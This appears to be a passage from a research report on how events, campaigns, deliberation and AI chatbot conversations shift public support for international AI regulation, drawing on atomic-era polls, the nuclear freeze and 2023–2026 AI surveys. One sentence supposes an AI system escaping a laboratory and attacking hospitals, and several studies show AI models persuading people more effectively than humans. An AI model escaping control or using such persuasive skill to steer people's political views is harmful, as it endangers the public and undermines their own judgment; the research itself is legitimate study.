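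At least three outcomes matter for an international agreement: concern about AI, support for regulating it, and support for regulating it internationally. Both sides of this dispute tend to treat public concern as if it led directly to political support. Hoes and Gilardi's published results are about concern. Trippenbach and colleagues measured something closer to support for regulation, though only by asking people to guess how they would behave. Neither team reports any effect on support for international regulation.

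Earlier results suggest that concern about AI is only weakly linked to support for international regulation. People in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment who saw AI as risky were not much more supportive of international rules than others. The 2018 arms-race warning did not clearly increase support for cooperation with China.

A message's effect can shrink between raising concern about AI and building support for a treaty. Suppose a message makes 10 people in every hundred newly concerned about AI. If half of them (five people) then decide to support regulation, and one in five of those wants the rules to be international, support for a treaty rises by one person per hundred. Detecting a one-point change reliably (with an 80% chance of a significant result) would take about 39,000 people per group when support is near 50%.

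The present harms that motivate people most may also be the weakest arguments for a treaty. A country can protect its children from chatbots with its own laws, and respondents in the seven-country experiment cared less about international rules for the workplace than for warfare. A message about jobs might increase demand for regulation but leave people content with national rules. A campaign for a treaty would also have to explain why national rules are not enough, for instance because an AI system that escapes from a foreign laboratory could attack hospitals anywhere.

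### What forty people can and cannot show

An imagined crisis between the United States and China is one way to make the need for cooperation vivid. Two small online trials asked participants to imagine being the American president. In the scenario, China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly and will soon control the country's military, and advisers recommend an immediate strike. Participants decided whether to authorize the strike, then answered questions about cooperation.

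The first trial had 42 participants from an online community where AI risk is a common topic. Those who read the scenario rated four kinds of cooperation as more likely within the next century. Their average estimate was 28% for mutual inspections of AI laboratories, compared with 23% in the control group, and 19% for a joint pause, compared with 13%. A combined test of all four questions was only just statistically significant. The second trial, with about 40 Americans, found no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation.

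The two results do not necessarily conflict, because one trial measured whether people expected two countries to cooperate and the other measured whether they wanted them to. Both trials were also far too small to detect a realistic effect. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference in average answers is about 0.62 standard deviations, whereas the best message in the vaccine experiment had an effect of 0.16. If the crisis scenario worked equally well, a trial of 40 people would miss the effect about 92% of the time. To be statistically significant, an estimate would have to be about four times too large, or even in the wrong direction. A trial would need about 610 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16.

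In the second trial, average agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was already above 6 on a seven-point scale, so a message could hardly raise it.

In the second trial, 90% of conservatives authorized the strike, compared with 20% of liberals. That 70-point gap is large enough to detect in a small sample. Even if only 10 people from each side answered, the margin of error would be about 31 points. A larger sample would probably give different figures, but a vivid story about a Chinese breakthrough may lead many conservatives to think first of a military response. The two groups' views on cooperation did not differ detectably, although a trial this small could have missed even a sizeable gap.

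## How events and campaigns have moved opinion since 1945

Survey experiments cannot show what happens when a danger stays in the news for months while campaigners and governments argue about it. Some evidence comes from the campaign for international control of atomic energy after 1945, the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s, and the growth of concern about AI since 2023. Some opinions changed a great deal in these periods, but the events were not randomly assigned, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the changes.

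### "One World or None"

After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb set out to frighten the public. The chemist Harold Urey told magazine readers in January 1946 that he was a frightened man and wanted to frighten them too. That spring the Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and others. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what the same bomb would do to Manhattan. The scientists argued that there was no defence against the bomb and that other countries would soon build their own, so only international control could keep anyone safe.

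World federalists wanted to go further and turn the UN into a federal government with its own laws and courts. Ghassim and Pauli note that some writers of the time expected the catastrophe of the Second World War to bring about a change on that scale.

The scientists' facts reached more of the public than their conclusion did. Eberhart (1947) reported on American surveys from June and August 1946, before and after the first bomb tests at Bikini Atoll. By August, 98% of people had heard of the bomb, and only 2% thought other countries could never make one. But well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence before other countries could make a bomb. Interviewers asked respondents how worried they thought people in the country were about the bomb, then how worried they were themselves. Half said they were not worried at all, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

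Most people who were not worried about the bomb still did not think they were safe. Only one in seven said they were calm because it posed no threat. Others said that worrying was useless or that it was the government's job. One apple picker, who earned a dollar a bushel, saw no reason to think about the bomb.

Even fewer people accepted that the danger called for international control. A third could not say what the UN was for. Those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, but most of them thought this meant handing the secret to foreign countries. Many also took comfort in the bomb's power, reasoning that no government would dare to start a war in which it might be used.

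### What pollsters asked about the bomb

*The Politics of Failure*, Graham's 1989 doctoral dissertation, collects 131 poll questions asked from 1945 to 1950 about the international control of atomic energy. The table shows some of the results, along with two from Gallup.

| Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Whether the United States could keep the bomb's secret to itself (Gallup) | 65% said no |
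| August 1945 to October 1946 | Sharing the secret with the UN or other countries | 60–79% against |
| Early 1946 | International control, even if the United States had to stop making bombs and destroy those it had | Majority in favour |
| 1946 | A stronger UN "with power to control armed forces of all nations, including the U.S." (Gallup) | 54% in favour |
| July 1946 | Letting an international body punish people who tried to make nuclear weapons | 77% in favour |
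| Mid-1946 | Handing American bombs to an international body unilaterally | 52% against |
| Late 1946 | The same kind of unilateral step | 68% against |

Many Americans were willing to accept a powerful authority over every country, including their own, but not to give up an advantage first. Their views on the secret of the atomic bomb are harder to reconcile, since most people opposed sharing it even though they expected to lose it anyway. Eberhart noticed that many people held both views without connecting them.

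Some apparent changes in public opinion came at least partly from differences in how pollsters worded their questions. Early in 1950, Gallup asked whether the United States should "try again to work out an agreement with Russia" on the atom bomb "before we try to make a Hydrogen bomb", and 49% said yes. Shortly afterwards, President Truman announced that the country would develop a hydrogen bomb. In a poll after the announcement, 69% wanted to try again for an agreement covering both bombs. The first question implied delaying an American weapon and the second did not, so the announcement may have changed few minds, although Graham treats the 20-point difference as a dramatic change of attitude.

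### The collapse of trust in the Soviet Union

Pollsters often asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate with the United States. Graham's averages show how far confidence fell:

| Period | Average share expecting cooperation |
|---|---|
| February to June 1942 | 41% |
| July 1942 to September 1945 | 48% |
| October 1945 to December 1946 | 37% |
| February 1947 to the news of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 | 22% |

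This fall of 26 points is larger than the effect of any single criticism in the nuclear ban treaty experiment, and it lasted for years. Confidence also rose and fell with the news. The National Opinion Research Center's *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries* (1947) reports that confidence peaked around the Yalta conference and the end of the war. Distrust peaked during the Iran crisis in the spring of 1946, and again that autumn, when talks at the UN and the Paris Peace Conference were going badly.

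Americans also became more willing to build bombs. In autumn 1945, 48% opposed making more, but by late 1946 only about a quarter did. The questions varied, so Graham considers the direction of this change reliable but not its size.

Confidence in Soviet cooperation had already dropped, and support for building bombs was already growing, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan in June 1946. The talks effectively ended with a UN vote on 30 December, so the plan's failure cannot have started either trend.

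Graham's evidence suggests that opinion also affected when the talks ended. Bernard Baruch, the financier who negotiated for the United States, followed the polls closely. When an adviser suggested breaking off the hopeless talks, Baruch refused, saying, "We must go on until the people generally come to the opinion we have." He asked for permission to finish in the autumn, once polls showed more support for building bombs and more hostility to the Soviet Union. Baruch had been waiting for the public to turn against disarmament, but someone who looked only at the dates could easily conclude that the end of the talks had caused the shift.

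The failure may still have made people more pessimistic. In early 1947 a third of Americans thought international control had a chance, while that October fewer than 15% rated the chances of successful talks as good. Even so, support for negotiating kept its lead, and it rose to between 60% and 69% after the news of the Soviet atomic test. This rise is the best evidence from the period that a frightening event made people more willing to cooperate, but within eight months support had fallen back to between 50% and 59%.

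### State legislatures and world government

The world federalists won their most visible victories in American state legislatures. Maryland asked Congress to approve "the principle of world federation" two years before Hiroshima, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1943* (1943), so fear of the bomb cannot explain all of these victories. Hartford Business Journal's *State House unanimously agrees* reports that six states (California, Connecticut, Florida, Maine, New Jersey and North Carolina) called in 1949 for a constitutional convention so that the United States could join a world federal government. The Maine State Legislature argued that the UN could neither enforce world law nor restrain a major power.

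These resolutions came more than two years after the Baruch Plan failed, when only about one American in five expected the Soviet Union to cooperate. Americans could distrust the Soviet Union and still support world government, and their distrust may even have strengthened the case for an authority able to enforce its rules. The conservative men in the Engagious focus groups reasoned similarly about China.

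However, a resolution is weaker evidence of public opinion than a poll. These resolutions committed the country to nothing, and a well-organized group could win one without most voters noticing. California legislators, for example, introduced theirs at the request of two leaders of the United World Federalists, the main American federalist organization. Congress also considered the idea. *Congress and Proposals for International Government* (1950) records at least eight resolutions before a Senate subcommittee, which held long hearings on them in early 1950.

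Several states soon reversed their positions. In 1951, Maryland repealed its resolutions of 1943 and 1949. The repeal, printed in the Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1951* (1951), warned of an attempt to "merge the sovereignty of the United States" into a federation that could tax people directly, put them on trial and take over member countries' gold reserves. In Maine, a state senator introduced the Maine State Legislature's *Joint Resolution Rescinding Proposal for Considering a Constitutional Convention* (1951), which cited "changing conditions". North Carolina gave a similar reason for withdrawing its request.

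The Korean War, which began in June 1950, is the obvious candidate for those conditions. By the end of that year, American soldiers were fighting Chinese troops. But veterans' and patriotic groups had also been campaigning for repeal, and Maryland's objections were about taxes, courts and gold rather than Korea. The war may have given legislators a reason to reconsider, while the opponents gave them arguments, but we cannot separate the two effects from the dates.

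Connecticut's request stood for decades before the state's House of Representatives voted 145 to 0 to withdraw it. At the time, one member admitted that he had not known it existed.

### Did fear lead to cooperation or to a larger arsenal?

Historians disagree about what the scientists' warnings achieved. Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the appeal to fear backfired because, once international control failed, frightened people were ready to accept the government's case for more weapons and for civil defence. Lawrence Wittner gives the campaigners more credit in *One World or None* (1993), his history of the movement. He argues that they won wide support for international control and that the Cold War then destroyed that support.

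The polls do not settle this dispute, because people could want both outcomes. In late 1946 most Americans favoured talks on international control, but only about a quarter opposed making more bombs. To test Boyer's claim, researchers would have needed to interview the same people repeatedly and see whether the most frightened became the keenest on weapons. No such study seems to exist. Eberhart's results suggest that fear had a limited role either way, since only a quarter admitted to being worried in 1946.

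Graham puts more of the blame on the campaigners' choice of message. Henry Wallace, a former vice president, criticized American policy in 1946 and called for cooperation with the Soviet Union just as trust in it was falling. About 40% of Americans had heard of his criticism, and 80% of those sided with his opponent, Secretary of State James Byrnes. Graham thinks Wallace should have concentrated on a narrower proposal, to stop making bombs for one year to help the negotiations, which had slightly more supporters than opponents that November. That is plausible, but such a slim lead might not have survived an attack by Baruch, who was already portraying Wallace as an appeaser.

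In February 1947, 64% of college graduates supported the international control that campaigners wanted, compared with 55% of all Americans. Graham found no sign that other people later adopted the graduates' views. He concludes that most people changed their minds in response to events they heard about directly, such as Soviet behaviour.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement asked Americans to support something simpler than international control. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York. Wisconsin's voters approved a freeze that September. In November, voters in eight more states approved it, and only Arizona's voters rejected it. About 60% of those who voted on the question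 that year supported the freeze.

Referendum results are in one way better evidence than polls, because people vote after a campaign in which both sides can speak. California voters approved a nuclear freeze with about 52% of the vote after the Reagan administration campaigned against it. National polls showed roughly 70% support for a mutual freeze, though California's voters may have differed from other Americans. The referendums were only advisory, so people could vote for a freeze without committing the government to one. Polls also found that most people opposed a freeze if the Soviet Union could cheat without being caught.

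The movement's growth and the public's support for a freeze may have had a common cause. President Reagan was expanding the American arsenal, and some of his officials had talked about surviving or winning a nuclear war. Both would have worried many people even without Forsberg's proposal. The idea of a mutual agreement was also popular long before 1980, as the polls on atomic energy show.

The share of Americans who were very interested in arms control rose from 16% in 1978 to 23% in 1982 and 29% in 1986, according to Gallup surveys for the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations, which Graham cites. The nuclear freeze movement may have contributed to the first increase, but it had faded by 1986. The second increase probably owed more to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who were by then meeting to discuss arms control.

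Campaigners are unreliable judges of their own influence. The Committee on the Present Danger, a group that wanted a stronger military, took credit for a rise in public support for military preparedness from the late 1970s, but Graham argues that it did not cause the rise.

### A hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it. Supporters of a nuclear freeze hoped the film would win people over, and the Reagan administration worried that it would. Because ABC had publicized the broadcast for weeks, researchers had time to plan surveys before and after it.

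William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University found almost no change in opinions on defence policy after *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the film made nuclear war more salient to viewers but had only modest effects on their policy views. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that viewers became less hopeful about surviving a nuclear war and more inclined to take action to prevent one.

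The film probably left policy views unchanged because it did not recommend a policy. A viewer horrified by the destruction of Kansas City could conclude that the country needed a nuclear freeze, or that it needed enough missiles to deter an attack. Secretary of State George Shultz argued for deterrence on ABC immediately after the broadcast, so the before-and-after studies measured the combined effect of the film and the government's reply. As in the recent experiments on human extinction, people took in a vivid danger without changing what they wanted done about it.

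Even a large change in opinion would have been hard to attribute to the film. People who chose to watch may have differed from those who did not, and the advance publicity could have influenced people before the first interviews. In the same week, the West German parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva. Comparing polls from October and December would have measured the combined effects of the film and these events.

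### When concern about AI rose

Only a few pollsters have published answers to the same question about AI over time. The table shows two American series, one from Pew Research Center and one from Reuters/Ipsos.

| Question | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | November 2021 | 37% |
| | December 2022 | 38% |
| | August 2023 | 52% |
| | August 2024 | 51% |
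| | June 2025 | 50% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | August 2026 | 36% |
| | September 2026 | 39% |

Concern about AI in Pew's surveys rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, then stayed level for two years. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In spring 2023, prominent researchers signed open letters calling for a pause in AI development and warning of human extinction. Meanwhile, people began using chatbots themselves and hearing about cheating in schools and threats to jobs. Pew took no reading between December and August, so its figures cannot show which of these mattered. But warnings, new models and news coverage all continued after 2023 without raising concern further, so concern does not simply grow with the number of warnings.

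By March 2026, before that summer's incidents, the Quinnipiac University Poll had reported that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education.

### The incidents and resignations of 2026

The Hugging Face incident became public during the summer of 2026. In September a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

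The 39% figure came from the same poll and was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. But if the August sample was about as large, the margin of error for the change between the two months is almost four points, so the three-point rise could be due to chance.

Other autumn polls found high concern but do not show whether it was new. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most wanted development slowed but not stopped. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In October, AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times.

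That 64% is almost the same as the 63% who gave the equivalent answer in February, before the summer, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The questions were not identical, and 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75% in February and 65% in October. This may not be a real fall, since people who would have said they were unsure may have picked "about right" when AP-NORC asked. But the results do not suggest that the summer's events made many more Americans want AI to slow down.

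Comparing polls with very different shares of undecided respondents can suggest a surge in concern that never happened. In October, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That was 18 points higher than the negative share in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September. But half of the September respondents called AI neither positive nor negative, because they were unsure or did not answer, while nearly everyone in the October poll chose between good and bad.

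### A widening gap between the parties

The national average may hide a change among Republicans. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought it was developing too fast. If the two polls are comparable, the gap between the parties grew from five points to about 25 in five months, mostly because Republicans became less worried.

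A party cue could explain this. Over the same period President Trump opposed a slowdown and called warnings about AI a "hoax". Republicans without a firm opinion could have followed him, as many did in his first term on abandoning the INF missile treaty. But differences in wording and samples may account for much of the gap between the two polls. YouGov would need to repeat its question to find out.

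Trump's influence also has limits. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and only about half of Republicans thought their own party was better able to handle it. Republicans' doubts about a slowdown may therefore be less settled than their views on issues the parties have argued about for decades.

### Did support for international rules rise too?

Nobody appears to have measured whether support for international AI rules rose in autumn 2026. Between January and June, Fathom, Fox News and the AI Policy Institute each asked Americans about international cooperation, but in different words, and no pollster seems to have repeated one of these questions after September. The Reuters/Ipsos poll came closest, with 73% prioritising safe development over staying ahead of the rest of the world. But a country can develop AI safely under its own laws, and there is no earlier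 figure to compare with the 73%.

Repeating an old question would show whether support had changed, but not why. The cause is easier to identify when an unexpected incident occurs while a survey is under way. Researchers can then compare people interviewed just before the incident with those interviewed just after, as long as the two groups are otherwise similar. This works for a sudden event like the hacking of a hospital, but not for a campaign that builds over months.

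The atomic polls suggest that surveys about an agreement should also ask about trust in China. In the late 1940s most Americans kept saying they wanted an agreement, even as they stopped believing that the Soviet Union would cooperate and became less willing to disarm first. A pollster who asked only about the agreement would have missed most of this change.

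## Deliberation, long conversations and how long effects last

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a paragraph to read and a minute to react. Someone deciding whether to support a real treaty might hear about it for months and question people who know more about it. Extra time and information could help a proposal by clarifying its purpose, or hurt it by raising objections that a short message leaves out. Researchers have studied events lasting days and conversations lasting minutes, and some have surveyed the same people again months later.

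### From random selection to a final vote

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to learn what the public would think about an issue if it had time to study it. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses such polls as a standard for assessing the influence of chatbots, describes the method. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens on a set of policies. Participants then read balanced material, meet in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Finally, they answer the original questions again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers.

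A citizens' assembly also starts with random selection, but its members write recommendations and adopt them by vote or consensus. A deliberative poll might find that support for AI inspectors had risen from 45% to 58%, whereas an assembly might propose a kind of inspection that no pollster had thought of. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticises deliberative polls for limiting people to options that the organisers chose in advance.

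According to *DeliberationBench*, deliberation can bring political opponents' views much closer together on complex policies, as opposed to issues that mainly symbolize identity. An AI treaty is probably a mixture of the two, because the rules for inspecting a data centre are technical, but national sovereignty is part of many sceptics' identity.

### Global assemblies on climate, gene editing and AI

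The first global citizens' assembly met online in 2021 to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. Its 100 members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks hearing evidence and debating, according to Curato, Chalaye and colleagues' 2023 evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. The organisers' facilitation guide records that only two members dropped out. At the UN climate summit in Glasgow on 1 November, members read out a declaration to uphold the Paris Agreement, Bürgerrat reports in *Global Assembly demands climate action*. The assembly ran from 7 October to 18 December, so members made their best-known statement less than four weeks in.

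A second assembly, on food and climate, finished in March 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) explains how the organisers chose the assembly's 105 members. An algorithm picked points on a world map, favouring populous regions, with a slight preference for those most threatened by climate change. Local organisations found candidates near each point, and the organisers selected members from these candidates. After 14 three-hour online sessions, the members agreed by consensus on 22 calls to action.

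In both assemblies, people from very different countries agreed on a text, but the texts don't show how many members changed their minds. People who already supported the Paris Agreement could have signed the 2021 declaration without learning anything. In it, members asked governments to keep an existing promise, not to accept a new authority.

The plan for genome editing was to hold a global assembly that built on national ones. Participedia, a database of public participation projects, describes a five-day meeting of 24 to 100 people who would recommend how to govern the technology. The British contribution was a four-day citizens' jury in September 2022. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) says that all 21 jurors were patients or relatives affected by genetic conditions. They considered whether the British government should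 ever consider changing the law to allow human embryo editing for serious conditions. Their experience qualified them well to discuss this, but they did not represent the British public, and the question was about national law.

The Australian jury had a better design for measuring change. Its preliminary report, *Genome Editing*, describes a control group of 21 people who took part in other parts of the project but not in the jury, and a later survey to see whether the jury had a lasting influence on its members. If the jury was about the same size, though, the margin of error for a difference in support between the two groups would be roughly 30 percentage points, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

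Deliberation on AI has so far been mostly local or only proposed. In November 2025, 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, which the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents alongside a survey of 734 residents. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* sets out five possible formats for assemblies on AI, including one that would review AI summits and scientific reports. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

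A set of online discussions comes closest to a before-and-after measurement on AI. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports that participants said whether they supported a policy, evaluated it clause by clause, and then answered again. Support rose every time. However, there was no control group, and people may feel some loyalty to a text they have just spent time improving. The policies also concerned how AI assistants should behave, not international authority. Published before-and-after figures on support for binding international rules are hard to find for any of these assemblies.

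### A weapons treaty after hearing both sides

A cheaper method is to put the briefing into the survey. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which had already used this method for nuclear weapons policy, surveyed 1,202 American adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Its questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took about 20 minutes and covered several policies, including an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which fire without a human decision. Under the treaty, countries would disclose how they used AI in weapons and let a UN agency inspect them.

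Respondents read an explanation of what these weapons were and why armies might want them. They rated two arguments for the treaty and two against it, then gave their own view. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the text. The table lists the arguments in the order respondents saw them, with the share who found each very or somewhat convincing.

| | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
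|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For:** weapons that operate on their own are too risky and could kill thousands of civilians | 81% | 81% | 83% | 75% |
| **Against:** AI weapons may be more accurate, and countries that refuse to sign or cheat would gain an advantage | 60% | 65% | 58% | 52% |
| **Against:** existing treaties already ban weapons that kill indiscriminately | 64% | 68% | 62% | 62% |
| **For:** existing law is not enough, because nobody can know how the weapons will behave in a real war | 74% | 78% | 75% | 64% |
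| **In favour of the treaty** | 74% | 75% | 77% | 63% |

At least 41% of people must have found both sides convincing, since 81% accepted the first argument and 60% the second. Republicans found the opposing arguments more convincing than Democrats did, yet supported the treaty almost as often. They seem to have thought the objections were reasonable but not decisive.

Independents were the least supportive, but they were not especially receptive to the opposing arguments. They were less impressed than Republicans by all four arguments. They had also followed AI less closely: 46% had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. Their lower support may come more from a lack of interest than hostility to the treaty.

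An ordinary poll can count people who have never considered what a treaty would require. These respondents had read about the inspectors and about the advantage cheats could gain, so those who gave their support had already seen one of the objections an opposing campaign would use. In the nuclear ban treaty experiment, by contrast, a single criticism with no reply often persuaded the Americans who read it.

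Some supporters were unenthusiastic about the treaty. Before the final question, respondents rated it from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Only 66% rated it above 5, while 74% favoured it, so at least 8% of respondents favoured the treaty but found it no better than tolerable. Among independents, 50% rated it above 5 and 63% favoured it.

The survey, like other polls that give everyone both sides, cannot show how the briefing changed respondents' views. The first and last arguments respondents read were both favourable. The text about the treaty did not mention that the US government opposed such a ban, a fact that could have served as a cue for many Republicans. The official margin of error of three points understates the uncertainty, because the sample came from online panels that people choose to join and the response rate was 7.9%.

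The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 81% favoured the same treaty in early 2024. Over the following year and a half, support fell by eight points among Democrats and two among Republicans. The 2024 survey also described a broader treaty, under which an international agency would inspect large-scale AI projects and countries would ensure that operators could always shut the systems down. 77% favoured it, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

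That is far more than the 55% who supported shared international AI standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll, though the wording and dates differ. Part of the gap comes from how the two surveys handled undecided people. In the institute's poll, 19% took neither side, while almost everyone in the Maryland survey took one. Among people who took a side, the institute found 68% in favour. The remaining gap of about nine points may come from the briefing, other differences between the surveys, or both.

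### Is a conversation better than a message?

Reading a briefing is less demanding than defending an opinion against someone who answers back. Psychologists have long expected people to change their minds more when they think hard about an argument or when it fits their values. Researchers can now use AI chatbots to test both ideas on thousands of people.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, each with more than 1,800 Americans. One was about immigration and the other about the role of teachers' social and political views in schools. The AI model GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways:

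- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's characteristics and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions that led participants to find their own reasons to reconsider

The approaches moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except that the interview had no significant effect on views about immigration. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message. Argyle and colleagues caution that each exchange lasted a few minutes at most, and that talking to a person face to face might work differently.

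Another experiment found that a short text can have a larger effect when people start with weak opinions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message of about 100 words on one of four little-discussed policies. One message argued that geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) "poses too many risks and should not be considered". The AI model GPT-4o wrote all four messages. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI, others read that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

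Across the four topics, the messages moved agreement by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The label made no significant difference, although almost everyone believed it. Messengers may still matter, because both labels described an expert and neither described someone with an obvious interest in the outcome, such as an international organization praising itself.

The 9.7-point figure may also be too high. Everyone read a persuasive message, so there was no untreated comparison group. Participants also saw their earlier answer when they rated the policy again. Some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers wanted. The geoengineering message opposed a technology without proposing who should restrict it.

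Later experiments found that conversations do persuade people more than static messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more than a 200-word message from the same model. For the larger model GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.6 points (52%).

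These results are compatible with those of Argyle and colleagues, whose experiments could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5 points. A 41% improvement on a three-point effect would be only 1.2 points. Argyle and colleagues' conversations also used much the same core arguments as their single messages, while Hackenburg and colleagues' models could add facts with every reply. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one simply told to be persuasive. The benefit of conversation may therefore come mainly from the extra information.

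Tailoring helped little in this study too, adding 0.4 points on average. Instructing the AI to use moral reframing, the technique behind patriotic appeals for the environment, worked worse than the simple instruction. The issues were British and mostly unrelated to treaties, so the study does not test patriotic arguments for international rules.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people, including world champion debaters and professional canvassers. The people moved opinion by 5 to 10 points, depending on the group, and AI did better than all of them. Its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, which again suggests that the quantity of information matters.

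This study also covers sceptics, although they were sceptical of British policies rather than international authority. Among people who had opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

### What remains after weeks or months

Researchers have followed up only some of these conversations, and most of the effects they measured on the day had faded by the follow-up. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after chatting for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. The table shows that result alongside the two British studies.

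| Conversation | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes with a bot about Republicans' views | One week | A small part of the effect |
| About nine minutes with GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| About 14 minutes with an AI | Five to ten months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| About 14 minutes with a human | Five to ten months | 0.4 of 7.3 points (not significant) |

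Opinion seems to return to where it started quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect that shrank to 40% of its original size in one month kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months. But about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, and the true effect remaining after ten months could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

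On these figures, the six-point rise in support from the invented treaty argument would shrink to a little over two points after a month and less than one after ten months. A campaign would have to repeat its case or make it shortly before a vote. Effects on behaviour can fade too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI conversations greatly increased donations to Save the Children on the day, but detected no effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

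One experiment appears to contradict this pattern. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on people's moral judgments was at least as large two weeks later as on the day of the conversation. But only about 50 people took part and the two-week result was barely statistically significant, so the larger studies are a better guide.

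The effects of deliberation might last longer, since psychologists expect opinions to be more stable when people have examined the arguments carefully. The 2026 experiments offer little support for this. Human persuaders wrote slowly and briefly, which gave participants more time to think of objections, yet their effects did not last better than the AI's. But a 14-minute chat is weak evidence about 68 hours of deliberation with 99 other people. Assembly members may also stay in touch, follow the news more closely and explain their conclusions to friends, all of which could reinforce what they learned. To test whether the effects last, organisers would need to poll members and a control group again a year later, with far more than 21 people in each.

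### The people who take part and the people who vote

Random selection determines who is invited, but not who accepts. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 people, half of whom favour strong international bodies. If 10% of the supporters and 5% of the sceptics accept, the pool will contain 50 supporters and 25 sceptics, and two-thirds of an assembly drawn from it will favour such bodies before it begins. Matching members to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and income, as the 2021 climate assembly did, would not correct this. Organisers would also have to ask candidates about international authority and balance the membership accordingly.

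Studies of long conversations have the same self-selection problem. Participants in the AI experiments were paid members of online panels who had chosen to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who would refuse may react differently. People who distrust both the UN and technology companies are unlikely to spend 15 minutes discussing a treaty with a chatbot.

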